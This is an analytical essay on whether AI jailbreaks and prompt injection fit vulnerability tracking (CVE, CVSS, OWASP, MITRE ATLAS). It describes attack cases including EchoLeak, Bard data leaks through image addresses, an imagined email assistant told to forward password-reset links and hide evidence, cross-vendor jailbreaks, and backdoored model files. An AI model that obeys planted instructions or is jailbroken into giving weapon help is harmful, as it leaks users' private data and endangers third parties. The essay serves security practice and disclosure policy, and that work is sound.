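# Treating AI jailbreaks like software vulnerabilities: what security practitioners argue and do

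## How software flaws are tracked, and where jailbreaks appear in the catalogues

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Those safeguards may be training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests, or a separate program (a classifier) that reads requests and blocks some of them. People have jailbroken chatbots for as long as the public has had them, and developers have fixed individual jailbreaks for just as long, mostly without a shared system for recording each jailbreak, how serious it was and whether it still works.

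When somebody finds a flaw in ordinary software, such as a browser or a router's firmware, an established process gives it a number, rates its severity, gives the maker time to fix it and then informs the public. Security practitioners disagree about how much of this process works for jailbreaks. A jailbreak may work on one attempt in five, or on several companies' models at once, and there may be no line of code to correct.

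### One bug, from discovery to publication

In an invented but typical case, a company sells software for running online shops. A researcher types a quotation mark into one shop's search box and gets a database error back. The error occurs because the software inserts whatever a customer types directly into a command in SQL, the standard database language. A customer who types a fragment of SQL can therefore make the database run it and return other customers' addresses.

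Programmers have long known this flaw as SQL injection. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, lists it as number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of general types of flaw. Each type is called a *weakness*. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a particular product that an attacker can exploit to break a security guarantee, in this case that customers see only their own data.

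The researcher reports the flaw to the company privately. The company's engineers enter the same input into the same version of the software and get the same error every time, so nobody has to argue about whether the flaw exists. Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, the company gets a limited time to fix it, often 90 days, before the researcher publishes. Some companies also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope.

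The next step is to assign an identifier. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known software vulnerability its own number, made up of the year and a serial number. MITRE has run the list since 1999 with US government funding and delegates most of the numbering to several hundred organisations, many of them software makers that number flaws in their own products. Each CVE record names the product, the affected versions and the kind of flaw.

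The maker or the US National Vulnerability Database usually then scores the flaw from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the formula. The scorer answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account or a victim who clicks on something, and how badly confidentiality, integrity and availability suffer. Anyone can reach the shop bug, and it exposes everything in the database but alters nothing, so it scores 7.5, or "high", under version 3.1. If the attacker could also change and delete records at will, the score would be 9.8. People disagree about how to apply these questions to an attack that works only some of the time.

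The repair, also well known, is to use a parameterized query, which sends the command and the customer's text to the database separately so the text can never act as a command. The company releases a new version and an advisory with the CVE number, and the researcher publishes the details. A shop owner who has never heard of SQL can look up the number and learn whether to update.

Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django with long experience of web security, told the analyst firm RedMonk in late 2023 that the usual process is to find a vulnerability, work out the fix, tell everyone and move on. He said this had broken down for a newer kind of flaw because he had no fix to pass on when he found it in somebody's application.

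### Willison's case for two words

The newer flaw was prompt injection, a name Willison had coined in September 2022 by analogy with the shop bug. His standard example is a translation tool. The developer puts an instruction to translate into French in front of whatever the user types, and sends both to a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. If the user types that he has changed his mind and would like a poem about a pirate, the model writes the poem instead of translating his message. It receives both sets of words as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which to obey.

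Prompt injection is input that makes a language model depart from its intended instructions. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page. Willison worried more about the indirect kind. He described to RedMonk an imaginary assistant, Marvin, with access to its owner's email. A stranger emails the owner instructions for Marvin to find any password-reset links, forward them and delete the evidence. Willison argued that nobody can safely build Marvin until a developer can show that it will ignore the stranger's instructions.

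A researcher had by then demonstrated something similar against Google's chatbot Bard. Instructions in a shared document made Bard leak earlier conversation to an outside server by putting the text in an image address. The researcher reported this privately, and Google closed that route for leaking data. Private reporting and a fix therefore solved part of the problem, but they did not stop the model from following instructions in documents. According to Willison, OpenAI had declined to treat a similar route out of ChatGPT as an issue.

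None of this requires the model to say anything forbidden, which is why Willison wants a separate word for jailbreaks. In March 2024, Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, preserves his definitions, which distinguish the two by their target. Prompt injection targets an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. Willison held that there is no prompt injection unless someone has joined trusted and untrusted text.

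The definitions reflect a distinction between content moderation and security. Willison told RedMonk that a successful jailbreak embarrasses the developer. His favourite was a role-play trick, long since fixed, that got a napalm recipe out of ChatGPT, and he pointed out that anyone who seriously wanted the recipe could find it elsewhere. A successful prompt injection against an assistant with access to private data lets the attacker steal that data. A filter that stops nearly all offensive output is therefore good enough, but a security barrier that works 99% of the time is not, because attackers keep trying until they find an attack that gets through, and may then share or sell it.

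Willison also thought that confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking did practical damage. People who resent chatbots' refusals see efforts to prevent prompt injection as more censorship, but even someone who wants a chatbot to write a racist poem for a lecture on racist poetry does not want it to give his email to strangers. Big companies confused the two as well. Willison found that a 27-page document accompanying Meta's release of safety tools in December 2023 mentioned prompt injection once, with a definition that described jailbreaking.

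The distinction still accurately describes who gets hurt: the application's own users in one case, and the developer's reputation or a third party in the other. It no longer describes the stakes well. The napalm argument assumes that a model can't tell people anything dangerous that they couldn't find themselves, which was a fair description of chatbots in 2023 but is false for any model that gives real help with an attack. Once a single success does serious harm, the argument about the last 1% applies to jailbreaks too. The technical difference is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Most chatbots put the developer's hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words, so a jailbreak typed into one of them also combines trusted and untrusted text.

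Still, the argument persuaded some people. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) describes having always considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection, until a conversation on X "completely changed my mind".

### Jailbreaks in the OWASP Top 10

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, took the opposite approach. It is best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, and since 2023 it has kept a similar list for applications built on language models. The lists have no legal force, but their vocabulary matters because, as Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, points out, auditors and corporate buyers treat the lists as a baseline.

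Prompt injection has ranked first, as LLM01, in every edition of OWASP's list. In the 2023 text, OWASP's *LLM01*, direct prompt injections are "also known as 'jailbreaking'" and occur when a malicious user overwrites or reveals the system prompt. This definition fits common usage poorly, because it counts coaxing a chatbot to recite its hidden instructions as jailbreaking and arguably excludes a trick that extracts a napalm recipe from a model with no system prompt.

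OWASP's 2025 edition, dated November 2024, no longer treats "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" as synonyms. In SC Media's paraphrase, jailbreaking is "essentially a subset of prompt injection" that gets a model to ignore its safety protocols. Schulhoff had abandoned this same view nine months earlier.

The 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August, seems to keep jailbreaks under the same heading. TechFeed, a Japanese news service, lists direct and indirect jailbreaks among the main risks in its summary of LLM01. Respan paraphrases the definition of prompt injection as any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether it comes from a user, an image, a tool or the model's stored memory. That definition is broad enough to include jailbreaks, but it also means that a figure for LLM01 does not separate them from attacks like the one on Marvin.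 Much of the edition's new material concerns agents, which are models that act through software tools instead of only replying.

### How a risk with few incidents came first

Hundreds of practitioners vote on the OWASP list, and until 2026 the vote alone decided the ranking. For the new edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read the records and that 6,639 of them, about 86%, had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight so that a single noisy year of data would not override the collective judgement of practitioners.

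Prompt injection won the vote, but on incident counts alone it would have missed the top ten. A simple model shows how it could still finish first. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 1 on the vote and another on incidents, and the final score weights the vote at 0.75 and incidents at 0.25. A risk with a perfect vote score and no incidents then scores 0.75. A rival with a perfect incident score needs more than two-thirds of the maximum vote score to pass it. OWASP's actual arithmetic may differ, but with weights like these, incident data can narrow the vote winner's lead and will rarely move it out of first place.

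OWASP explains the gap by saying that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP calls this a "defense effect", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Invicti, a security vendor, concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

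That explanation could be true, since any count of recorded harm includes only what got past the defenders. But it would fit almost any low number, and OWASP interprets its other big mismatch the opposite way. Voters ranked misinformation (false output that people or programs act on) near the bottom, while the incident record put it near the top, and OWASP concluded that voters had underrated the risk. Both interpretations may be right. But if a low count can be credited to good defence and a high count is taken as evidence of risk, no result could have counted against the voters' first choice.

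Wilson's remarks to ReversingLabs are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. He recalled that when the list began, prompt injection looked comparable to SQL injection, something careful developers could mostly avoid. He now regards it as unavoidable, and says that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reported from a London conference that another OWASP member, Ariel Fogel, was still calling it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. If models are falling behind, then whatever keeps the count down must lie outside the model, in limits on what a manipulated model can reach, which OWASP recommends. A narrower version of OWASP's explanation therefore remains plausible, in which many injections manipulate the model but achieve nothing worth recording.

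But a low count has other possible causes, and the way attacks are classified looks like a stronger one. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges the ten risks in concentric rings, with ways in on the outside, then amplifiers, then final impacts at the centre. In this arrangement, one attack passes through several of the ten risks. For example, an injected instruction gets in, an assistant with too many permissions carries it out, and private data leaks. A classifier that has to file this attack under a single heading may well choose the leak or the excessive permissions, because those are what the victim noticed and wrote down. The corresponding categories, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, rank second and third.

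Victims may also fail to notice the injection. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) reproduces an example from OWASP's entry in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or an issue tracker. The user's model reads the text and copies out a database under the user's credentials, which could look like an employee's normal work in the logs.

Vulnerability databases developed around flaws in products that customers install and update. A company that fixes a flaw in a chatbot on its own servers without announcing it may leave no public record, and practitioners dispute whether many such flaws are eligible for a CVE number. Jailbreaks are especially likely to go unrecorded, since the person who carries one out already has what they wanted and has no reason to report it.

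Criminals may make little use of prompt injection because easier methods are still profitable, which is the possibility OWASP would least welcome. In late 2023, Willison knew of demonstrations "all over the place" but of nobody who had lost money. That is weak evidence three years later, with many more agents in use, but security practitioners can keep voting for the danger they have discussed most.

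Incident counts cannot separate these explanations, because all of them predict a low count. Counts of attempted attacks would help. If defences are responsible, companies that run these applications should see many attempts and few successes, with clearly more successes at firms that spend little on defence. If attackers are rarely trying, attempts should be scarce. To test whether prompt injections are being filed under other categories, researchers could relabel by hand a few hundred records filed under data leaks and excessive agency, allowing several causes for each. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 incidents tagged with OWASP categories, would be a reasonable place to start. Comparing private bug-bounty reports with published records would show how much the databases miss. Companies could also plant harmless injections in their own systems to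 see how many their staff detect. Until someone gathers such data, the effect of defences is a plausible guess, and prompt injection's first-place ranking is based on the vote.

### ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is an unranked catalogue of what attackers do. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Its main units are tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an operation, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, 14 of which have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on one, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise against.

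In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a project with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies to the catalogue, which is also moving to monthly releases. They also describe a maturity filter that lets defenders separate attacks that have happened from those that are only possible. A technique is "Feasible" if it works in research, "Demonstrated" if it has succeeded in a trial against a realistic system, and "Realized" if real attackers have used it. MITRE labels mining academic journals for attack ideas Feasible and acquiring datasets Demonstrated, but it labels the broader technique of acquiring public AI artifacts of any kind Realized.

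ATLAS is closer to Willison's view than OWASP is, because it lists LLM Prompt Injection and LLM Jailbreak as separate techniques. MITRE labels the jailbreak entry, AML.T0054, as Realized, so it considers jailbreaking to be past the stage of laboratory demonstrations. It lists the entry under two tactics, privilege escalation and defense evasion.

Neither tactic fits jailbreaks closely. MITRE defines privilege escalation as trying to gain higher-level permissions, such as those of an administrator account, and defense evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. Someone who persuades a public chatbot to explain how to make a poison gains no new account and may not care about being detected. The tactics fit better when an intruder jailbreaks a company's internal assistant as a step towards something else. The analogy with permissions works well there, because the model will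 now do things for the intruder that it would have refused before. ATLAS took its framework from a catalogue about defending an organisation's network, and a jailbreak is easiest to place in that framework when the victim is an organisation.

Security teams can use the catalogued techniques in planning. They can check which ones they would notice, or describe an incident in terms that another team will recognise. Cunningham and Dotter mention scripted exercises that rehearse a prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

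Either catalogue is much less useful to someone reporting a specific jailbreak. For the shop bug, CWE number 89 identified the kind of flaw, while the CVE identifier referred to that flaw in one particular product, and its record showed that one version had it and the next did not. LLM01 and AML.T0054 are like the CWE number in that they name only a kind of flaw. A researcher who finds a new jailbreak for one company's model can attach both labels to it, but the same labels apply to every other jailbreak. Neither shows which model the jailbreak works on or whether the company has since fixed it. OWASP's labels also change between editions. Respan warns that LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but means unbounded consumption, the running-up of huge computing bills, in the 2026 one.

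## Whether a jailbreak qualifies for a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier would name one flaw in one product, which LLM01 and AML.T0054 do not do. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the identifiers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The rules define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition adds conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". A CNA may not refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI, and it should assign one if it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort.

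### Three cases under the definition

A flaw that lets an attacker get a user's private data from an assistant clearly fits the CVE definition of a vulnerability, because the user loses confidentiality. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. Researchers at Aim Labs had found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. An attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass private data to the attacker, without the victim clicking on anything. EchoLeak made the kind of attack Willison had imagined against Marvin possible in a commercial product.

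A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent is much harder to classify. It leaks no user's data, alters no records and doesn't take the chatbot offline. Of the security impacts that the CVE rules give as examples, only "another violation of security policy" might fit, and it is unclear whether a developer's rules on forbidden content are a security policy or just a content policy.

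A rule that counts more heavily against the jailbreak is that getting past "inherently imperfect detection" is normally not a vulnerability. Antivirus software is one example, and nobody expects a CVE identifier for every virus it misses. A classifier that checks requests for signs of weapon-making is the same sort of detection, and refusal training arguably is too. A jailbreak could still qualify if the safeguard were fundamentally ineffective or had a specific bug, such as a programming error that switched the classifier off for some requests.

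The earlier version of the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* had a different exception, for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". Under that wording, a jailbreak that got past an advertised filter for nerve-agent recipes might have qualified for a CVE identifier. The August revision dropped the wording. Both versions gave their exceptions only as examples, so a CNA could still argue that such a failure qualifies, but the change makes an identifier for an ordinary jailbreak less likely.

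The third case is a model file with a deliberately planted backdoor. Suppose someone publishes a copy of a popular model that behaves normally until a secret phrase appears, and then writes insecure code. The rules allow but do not require CNAs to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. A CVE identifier would be useful because the bad file is a distinct object that a company can look for on its servers and delete.

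### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model is a file of numbers, called weights, and that the exploitable flaws are in the software that loads and serves it. NVIDIA sorts most proposed CVEs for models into three categories. Some describe bugs in an application or framework, such as careless handling of user sessions, and NVIDIA would assign the CVE to that software. Others describe supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights, which NVIDIA would handle by checking where files come from. The rest describe statistical behaviours, including bias, memorised training data and susceptibility to hostile inputs. Jailbreaks belong in this last group, and NVIDIA doesn't consider them vulnerabilities.

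Before giving any model a CVE identifier, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. It answers no to both in almost every case. Its one exception is deliberate poisoning of the training data, which can leave a reproducible backdoor in particular weights, though NVIDIA thinks supply-chain checks often handle even this better.

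The question about intended function is the weaker of the two. NVIDIA says a jailbroken model "applies its parameters as trained", which is true, but a program with a bug also runs its instructions as written. The developer's intent is what matters, and a developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests intends it to refuse them. NVIDIA's comparison with SQL injection, where the flaw is in the application and not in the database, is also weak. Programmers can fix SQL injection in their application with a parameterized query, but somebody building on a language model has no equivalent fix, and the refusals are partly inside the weights. NVIDIA also describes the CVE definition as if it covered only confidentiality, integrity and availability, leaving out the security policy.

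Whether a CVE record would be useful is a better question. A record showing only that a model can be jailbroken would help nobody, because that is true of every model. But some jailbreaks work on one model and fail on another, and a company choosing between two downloadable models might well want to know which one is vulnerable. For those jailbreaks, NVIDIA's own test could favor assigning a CVE identifier.

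### What the CVE programme has decided

The programme has had a working group on AI since August 2024, according to the security vendor Zafran. That December, the group told the CVE Board (2024), which governs the programme, that it had written a survey to determine what is "CVE-able" in AI. One board member wanted guidance urgently, because outside organisations might otherwise shape the scope of CVEs in AI. The group then asked its members about specific cases in which they would assign a number. Notes of the CVE Board (2025) meeting in January describe "surprisingly mixed results". (Microsoft's Copilot produced the first draft of the notes, so it is hard to know who was surprised.)

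By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations releasing AI products, to clarify when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE number. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, a milder form of NVIDIA's position. The Board discussed whether to publish a white paper or a blog post. It also discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

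A final version does not seem to have appeared. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI in July 2026 that drew more than 700 registrations, but it was about AI tools that find ordinary software bugs and the large number of reports that result. The August rules list no changes about flaws in AI models. CNAs therefore decide case by case, under general rules that the working group's members interpreted differently.

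They have assigned CVE identifiers anyway. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. The system labelled roughly 2,000 of them (about 1.57%) as relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these (1.05% of the total) were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain. The other 670 or so (0.52% of the total) involved attacks on the AI itself, with more of them from 2024 onwards.

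These figures fit the working group's view that most of the problems are in ordinary software, but they can't confirm it, because a CVE list contains only the issues that CNAs agreed to number. The smaller figure is also sensitive to classification errors, since wrongly flagging one record in 200 would produce about 640 false hits, nearly as many as the whole adversarial category.

### Thacker and Miessler

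In November 2025, two friends who work in security argued publicly about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, wrote in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that it usually isn't. He estimated that in around 95% of cases, the real flaw is what the application allows a manipulated model to do.

Thacker's example is an assistant that reads email. A hostile message might make it leak a summary by loading an image from the attacker's server, sending an email or fetching a web address. Each of these needs a different fix, even though the injection is much the same. The developer can block images from unknown sites, make the user approve outgoing mail, or stop the assistant from fetching addresses that the user didn't supply. Thacker complained that companies were closing such reports as duplicates because they all contained the words "prompt injection",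 which cost bounty hunters money. He advised researchers to name the actual bug, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

Daniel Miessler (2025) disagreed, arguing in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* that prompt injection is one. He compared an application built on a language model to the Pope, who is vulnerable when he walks among crowds, even though his job requires it and he accepts the risk. Miessler also pointed out that everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability, and that it has the same cause, a system that can't tell instructions from data. He worried that people who see prompt injection as simply how language models work will stop looking for a different design, such as one with signed instructions.

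Much of this disagreement is about the word "vulnerability". Miessler cites CWE number 89 as proof that SQL injection is a vulnerability, but the CWE is a catalogue of weaknesses, and it also lists prompt injection, as number 1427. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of that entry kept by Luxembourg's incident-response centre, explains prompt injection much as Miessler does. In CVE vocabulary, SQL injection and prompt injection are both weaknesses, and the vulnerability is the shop's search box or the assistant's unrestricted image loading. Miessler nearly accepts this distinction in a note, where he concedes that bounty programmes need to see a specific attack and its impact.

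Thacker and Miessler also disagree about who has to fix what. A little-noticed CVE rule is useful here because it covers products that are vulnerable through their use of another product's function. If the function can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE identifier. If it can't, one identifier covers them all. Thacker believes developers can usually build safely around a model that follows hostile instructions. On that view, each application that fails to do so gets its own identifier, and its developer has to fix it. If Miessler is right that the flaw is in the model, securing applications one by one leaves it in place, and model makers have to find a better design. Thacker's advice is better for someone filing a report now, because developers can already make the repairs he recommends, while the model designs Miessler calls for don't exist yet.

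Jailbreaks are a problem for Thacker's position, however, because his reasoning supports calling at least the serious ones vulnerabilities. He accepts that prompt injection is itself a vulnerability in the remaining 5% of cases, such as an AI system that reads security logs and raises alerts. If an attacker plants text in the logs that makes the system ignore a real threat, no change elsewhere in the application will help, short of having a person check every alert. Changes elsewhere also don't help when a public chatbot explains how to make a poison, because the harm is in the answer and there is no image loading or outgoing mail to restrict.

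### Russell's four reports to Microsoft

The engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot to Microsoft. According to the security firm TecnetOne, Copilot revealed its system prompt through both direct and indirect prompt injection, accepted a file type its upload filter was supposed to block, and ran commands inside its isolated Linux environment. Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by the website HackingPassion.

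Microsoft's reason was that nothing had crossed a security boundary, because the effects stayed within the user's own session and Russell had not reached anyone else's data or gained extra privileges. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so Microsoft couldn't blame a limitation that all language models share.

Russell's comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could have blocked those inputs, but it doesn't show that they did any harm, which is what Microsoft disputed. Microsoft has also been fairly consistent about its boundary. It gave CVE identifiers to EchoLeak and to another data leak from Copilot in 2026, CVE-2026-24301, which TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes. But a test based on the user's own session would exclude nearly every chatbot jailbreak, because the user is the attacker and the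 eventual victim is someone who never used the product.

Without the label, Microsoft owes Russell no repair and its customers no notice, and a company that relied on the upload filter would have to learn of the problem from the press. CVE rules give the supplier's CNA the first decision in most cases. Once a flaw is public, a refusal goes to a higher body in the programme, called a Root, which must make its own determination. A researcher can win this way, as in a dispute the CVE Board discussed in January 2026, in which one CNA at first denied that an issue was a vulnerability and another eventually published the record.

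AI developers, too, may soon get to decide first whether a jailbreak of their own models qualifies for a CVE identifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA is calling for AI companies to be more closely involved in the program, and that some could become CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs).

### A public notice without a CVE number

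CERT/CC, a US coordination centre for software flaws, has already published a notice about jailbreaks, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211. It covers one jailbreak that affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and another that affected seven of the eight. Each worked with almost identical wording on every service it affected. CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but added that the risk was higher because they were systemic, and that an attacker could use them to get help with weapons, phishing emails or malware. It reported that various vendors had changed their services in response.

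The only vendor statement in the notice is from DeepSeek, which called the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural-level vulnerability. CERT/CC accordingly lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak in one part of the notice, but as affected in another. Both entries are defensible, depending on what "affected" means, but they could easily mislead a reader who only wants to know whether the jailbreak worked on DeepSeek.

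CERT/CC used its own numbers for the two jailbreaks and listed no CVE identifiers. One notice per technique suits a jailbreak that works across different companies' models. CVE rules would probably have required several identifiers, because products should get separate ones if they don't share vulnerable code or if it's unclear whether they do. A jailbreak that worked on eight companies' models could therefore have needed eight CVE records.

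### What it would mean to fix one

Many objections to CVE numbers for jailbreaks are about whether a jailbreak can be fixed. NVIDIA wants CVE numbers reserved for "discrete, fixable weaknesses". But under CVE rules, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should assign numbers whether or not a fix is available, so fixability can't be a formal requirement.

The lack of version numbers does not by itself rule out a CVE identifier for a jailbreak. A developer may change a hosted model at any time without announcing it, but a CVE record can identify the affected product by date, and the CVE programme has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVEs for cloud flaws that need no action from customers, and Google later did the same.

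Such a record is still less useful than one for installed software. GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, had a flaw that let attackers steal private content through prompt injection. The record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed three ranges of affected versions, so customers could check whether their own copies had the flaw. Nobody outside the company that runs a chatbot can reinstall last month's version to check a claimed repair, and retraining could bring an old jailbreak back without any visible change.

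A stronger version of the objection is that jailbreaks can't be fixed even in principle. Supporters of this view can cite a proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026). Apostol Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in NIST's announcement of the proof that however many guardrails a developer builds, some adversarial prompt could get past them all.

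Vassilev models guardrails as a checker that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts the statement only if the proof is valid. His main theorem, which assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power, is that for every checker there is some true statement it will never accept, whatever proof it receives. The true statement he uses is that every program that outputs a certain adversarial prompt, *x*, is longer than *n* bits.

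Suppose the checker accepts this for some large *n*. A program could then go through all prompts and proofs in order and output the first *x* for which the checker accepts. That program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. But the checker has just accepted a proof that no program shorter than *n* bits outputs *x*. Because of this contradiction, a reliable checker never accepts the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

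The argument establishes a limit on proving how compressible a prompt is. Vassilev concludes from it that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but he doesn't show how this follows. A filter can refuse a request for a bomb recipe without computing the length of the shortest program that would print the request. A filter that refuses everything stops every jailbreak, so a theorem can rule out complete protection only if it also requires the filter to let acceptable requests through.

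Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, include that requirement. They consider a model that can produce any finite string, and a filter that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. They prove that such a filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every string, whether it is forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrasings but not for a ban on all programs that would do something harmful when run, and any filter for that ban makes infinitely many mistakes.

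Even that result leaves plenty of room for defence. Amer and colleagues point out that infinitely many mistakes can still be rare in ordinary use, although an attacker will look for them. If outputs have a maximum length, as they do in practice, a perfect filter exists in principle, though it may be impossible to find. Vassilev extends his theorem to prompts of limited length, but he relies on the same argument about compressibility. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) presents another impossibility result, for defences that rewrite prompts while leaving safe ones unchanged. It does not cover systems whose classifiers may reject a request.

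None of these proofs rules out fixing a single known jailbreak. Vassilev himself recommends updating guardrails with newly discovered prompts, and warns only against patching a model once and expecting it to be safe forever. Software companies likewise fix and number bugs one at a time, without promising that the next version will have none.

In practice, it is hard to decide what a jailbreak fix covers. The parameterized query in the shop blocked every variation of the attack, but a developer who blocks the exact wording of a jailbreak may leave a paraphrase working. Researchers writing for the Cloud Security Alliance had this problem after they reported a data leak in an agent they had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix within two months, but the researchers' tests suggested that the fix mainly made a filter recognise their particular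 prompts. CVE rules allow a CNA to treat whatever an incomplete fix leaves open as a new vulnerability or keep it under the old number. For a jailbreak, either choice would require the developer to disclose whether it had blocked one wording or also tested the fix against paraphrases.

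## Scoring the severity of an attack that works only some of the time

Under the current version of CVSS, a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent could score either 0 or 8.7, depending on how the scorer interprets "integrity".

### A jailbreak under CVSS

The version 4.0 specification of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) gives a base score of 0 to a flaw that doesn't harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. FIRST describes integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", and a jailbreak doesn't change the system's stored information. But FIRST's definition of a high integrity impact also includes "a complete loss of protection". A scorer who thinks a bypassed safeguard fits those words would get 8.7, assuming anyone on the internet can carry out the jailbreak without special access or another person's help.

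Zero is probably the more faithful answer, because FIRST's example of lost protection is an attacker who can modify any file the system protects, but it doesn't help anyone decide how quickly to respond. Under FIRST's rules, a product's maker can flag a danger to people, but the flag doesn't change the score. A customer can raise the score for its own installation if the flaw could predictably injure someone, though only if the flaw already harms integrity or availability. A hospital could do this for a vulnerable infusion pump, but the victim of a poisoning has no installation of the chatbot to assess.

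*Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bounty platform Intigriti, recommends CVSS for many AI security findings and customer-specific scoring for AI safety. A data leak like EchoLeak would then get an ordinary CVSS score, but two companies could score the same jailbreak in ways that can't be compared.

CVSS also has no field for how often an attack succeeds. FIRST explicitly leaves the number of attempts out of its question about attack complexity. The closest question is Attack Requirements, which is answered "None" or "Present". "Present" covers race conditions, in which an attack works only if operations inside the program run in the right order, and FIRST notes that the attacker may have to launch such an attack several times. The randomness in a model's replies arguably counts as a similar condition, but a jailbreak that works one time in three would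 get the same answer as one that works one time in 3,000.

That answer also doesn't lower the score much. In an example from Checkmarx, a security vendor, a server flaw still scores 9.2, or "critical", even though an attacker can exploit it only by winning a race condition. The high score is reasonable because the attacker can keep trying with a script, and one success gives full control of the server. It is also reasonable for jailbreaks where the attacker needs only one good response from the model.

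### What a 99% fix leaves

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. An attacker needs 50 attempts on average to succeed once.

The developer then releases a fix that removes 99% of the successes, which leaves a success rate of 0.02%. The chance of at least one success is now about 2% over 100 attempts, but 63% over 5,000. An attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts on average, which is enough to stop most people who type each one by hand. It may not stop someone with a script, unless the developer notices the attempts and closes the account. If each attempt costs one cent, the average cost of a success has risen from 50 cents to $50.

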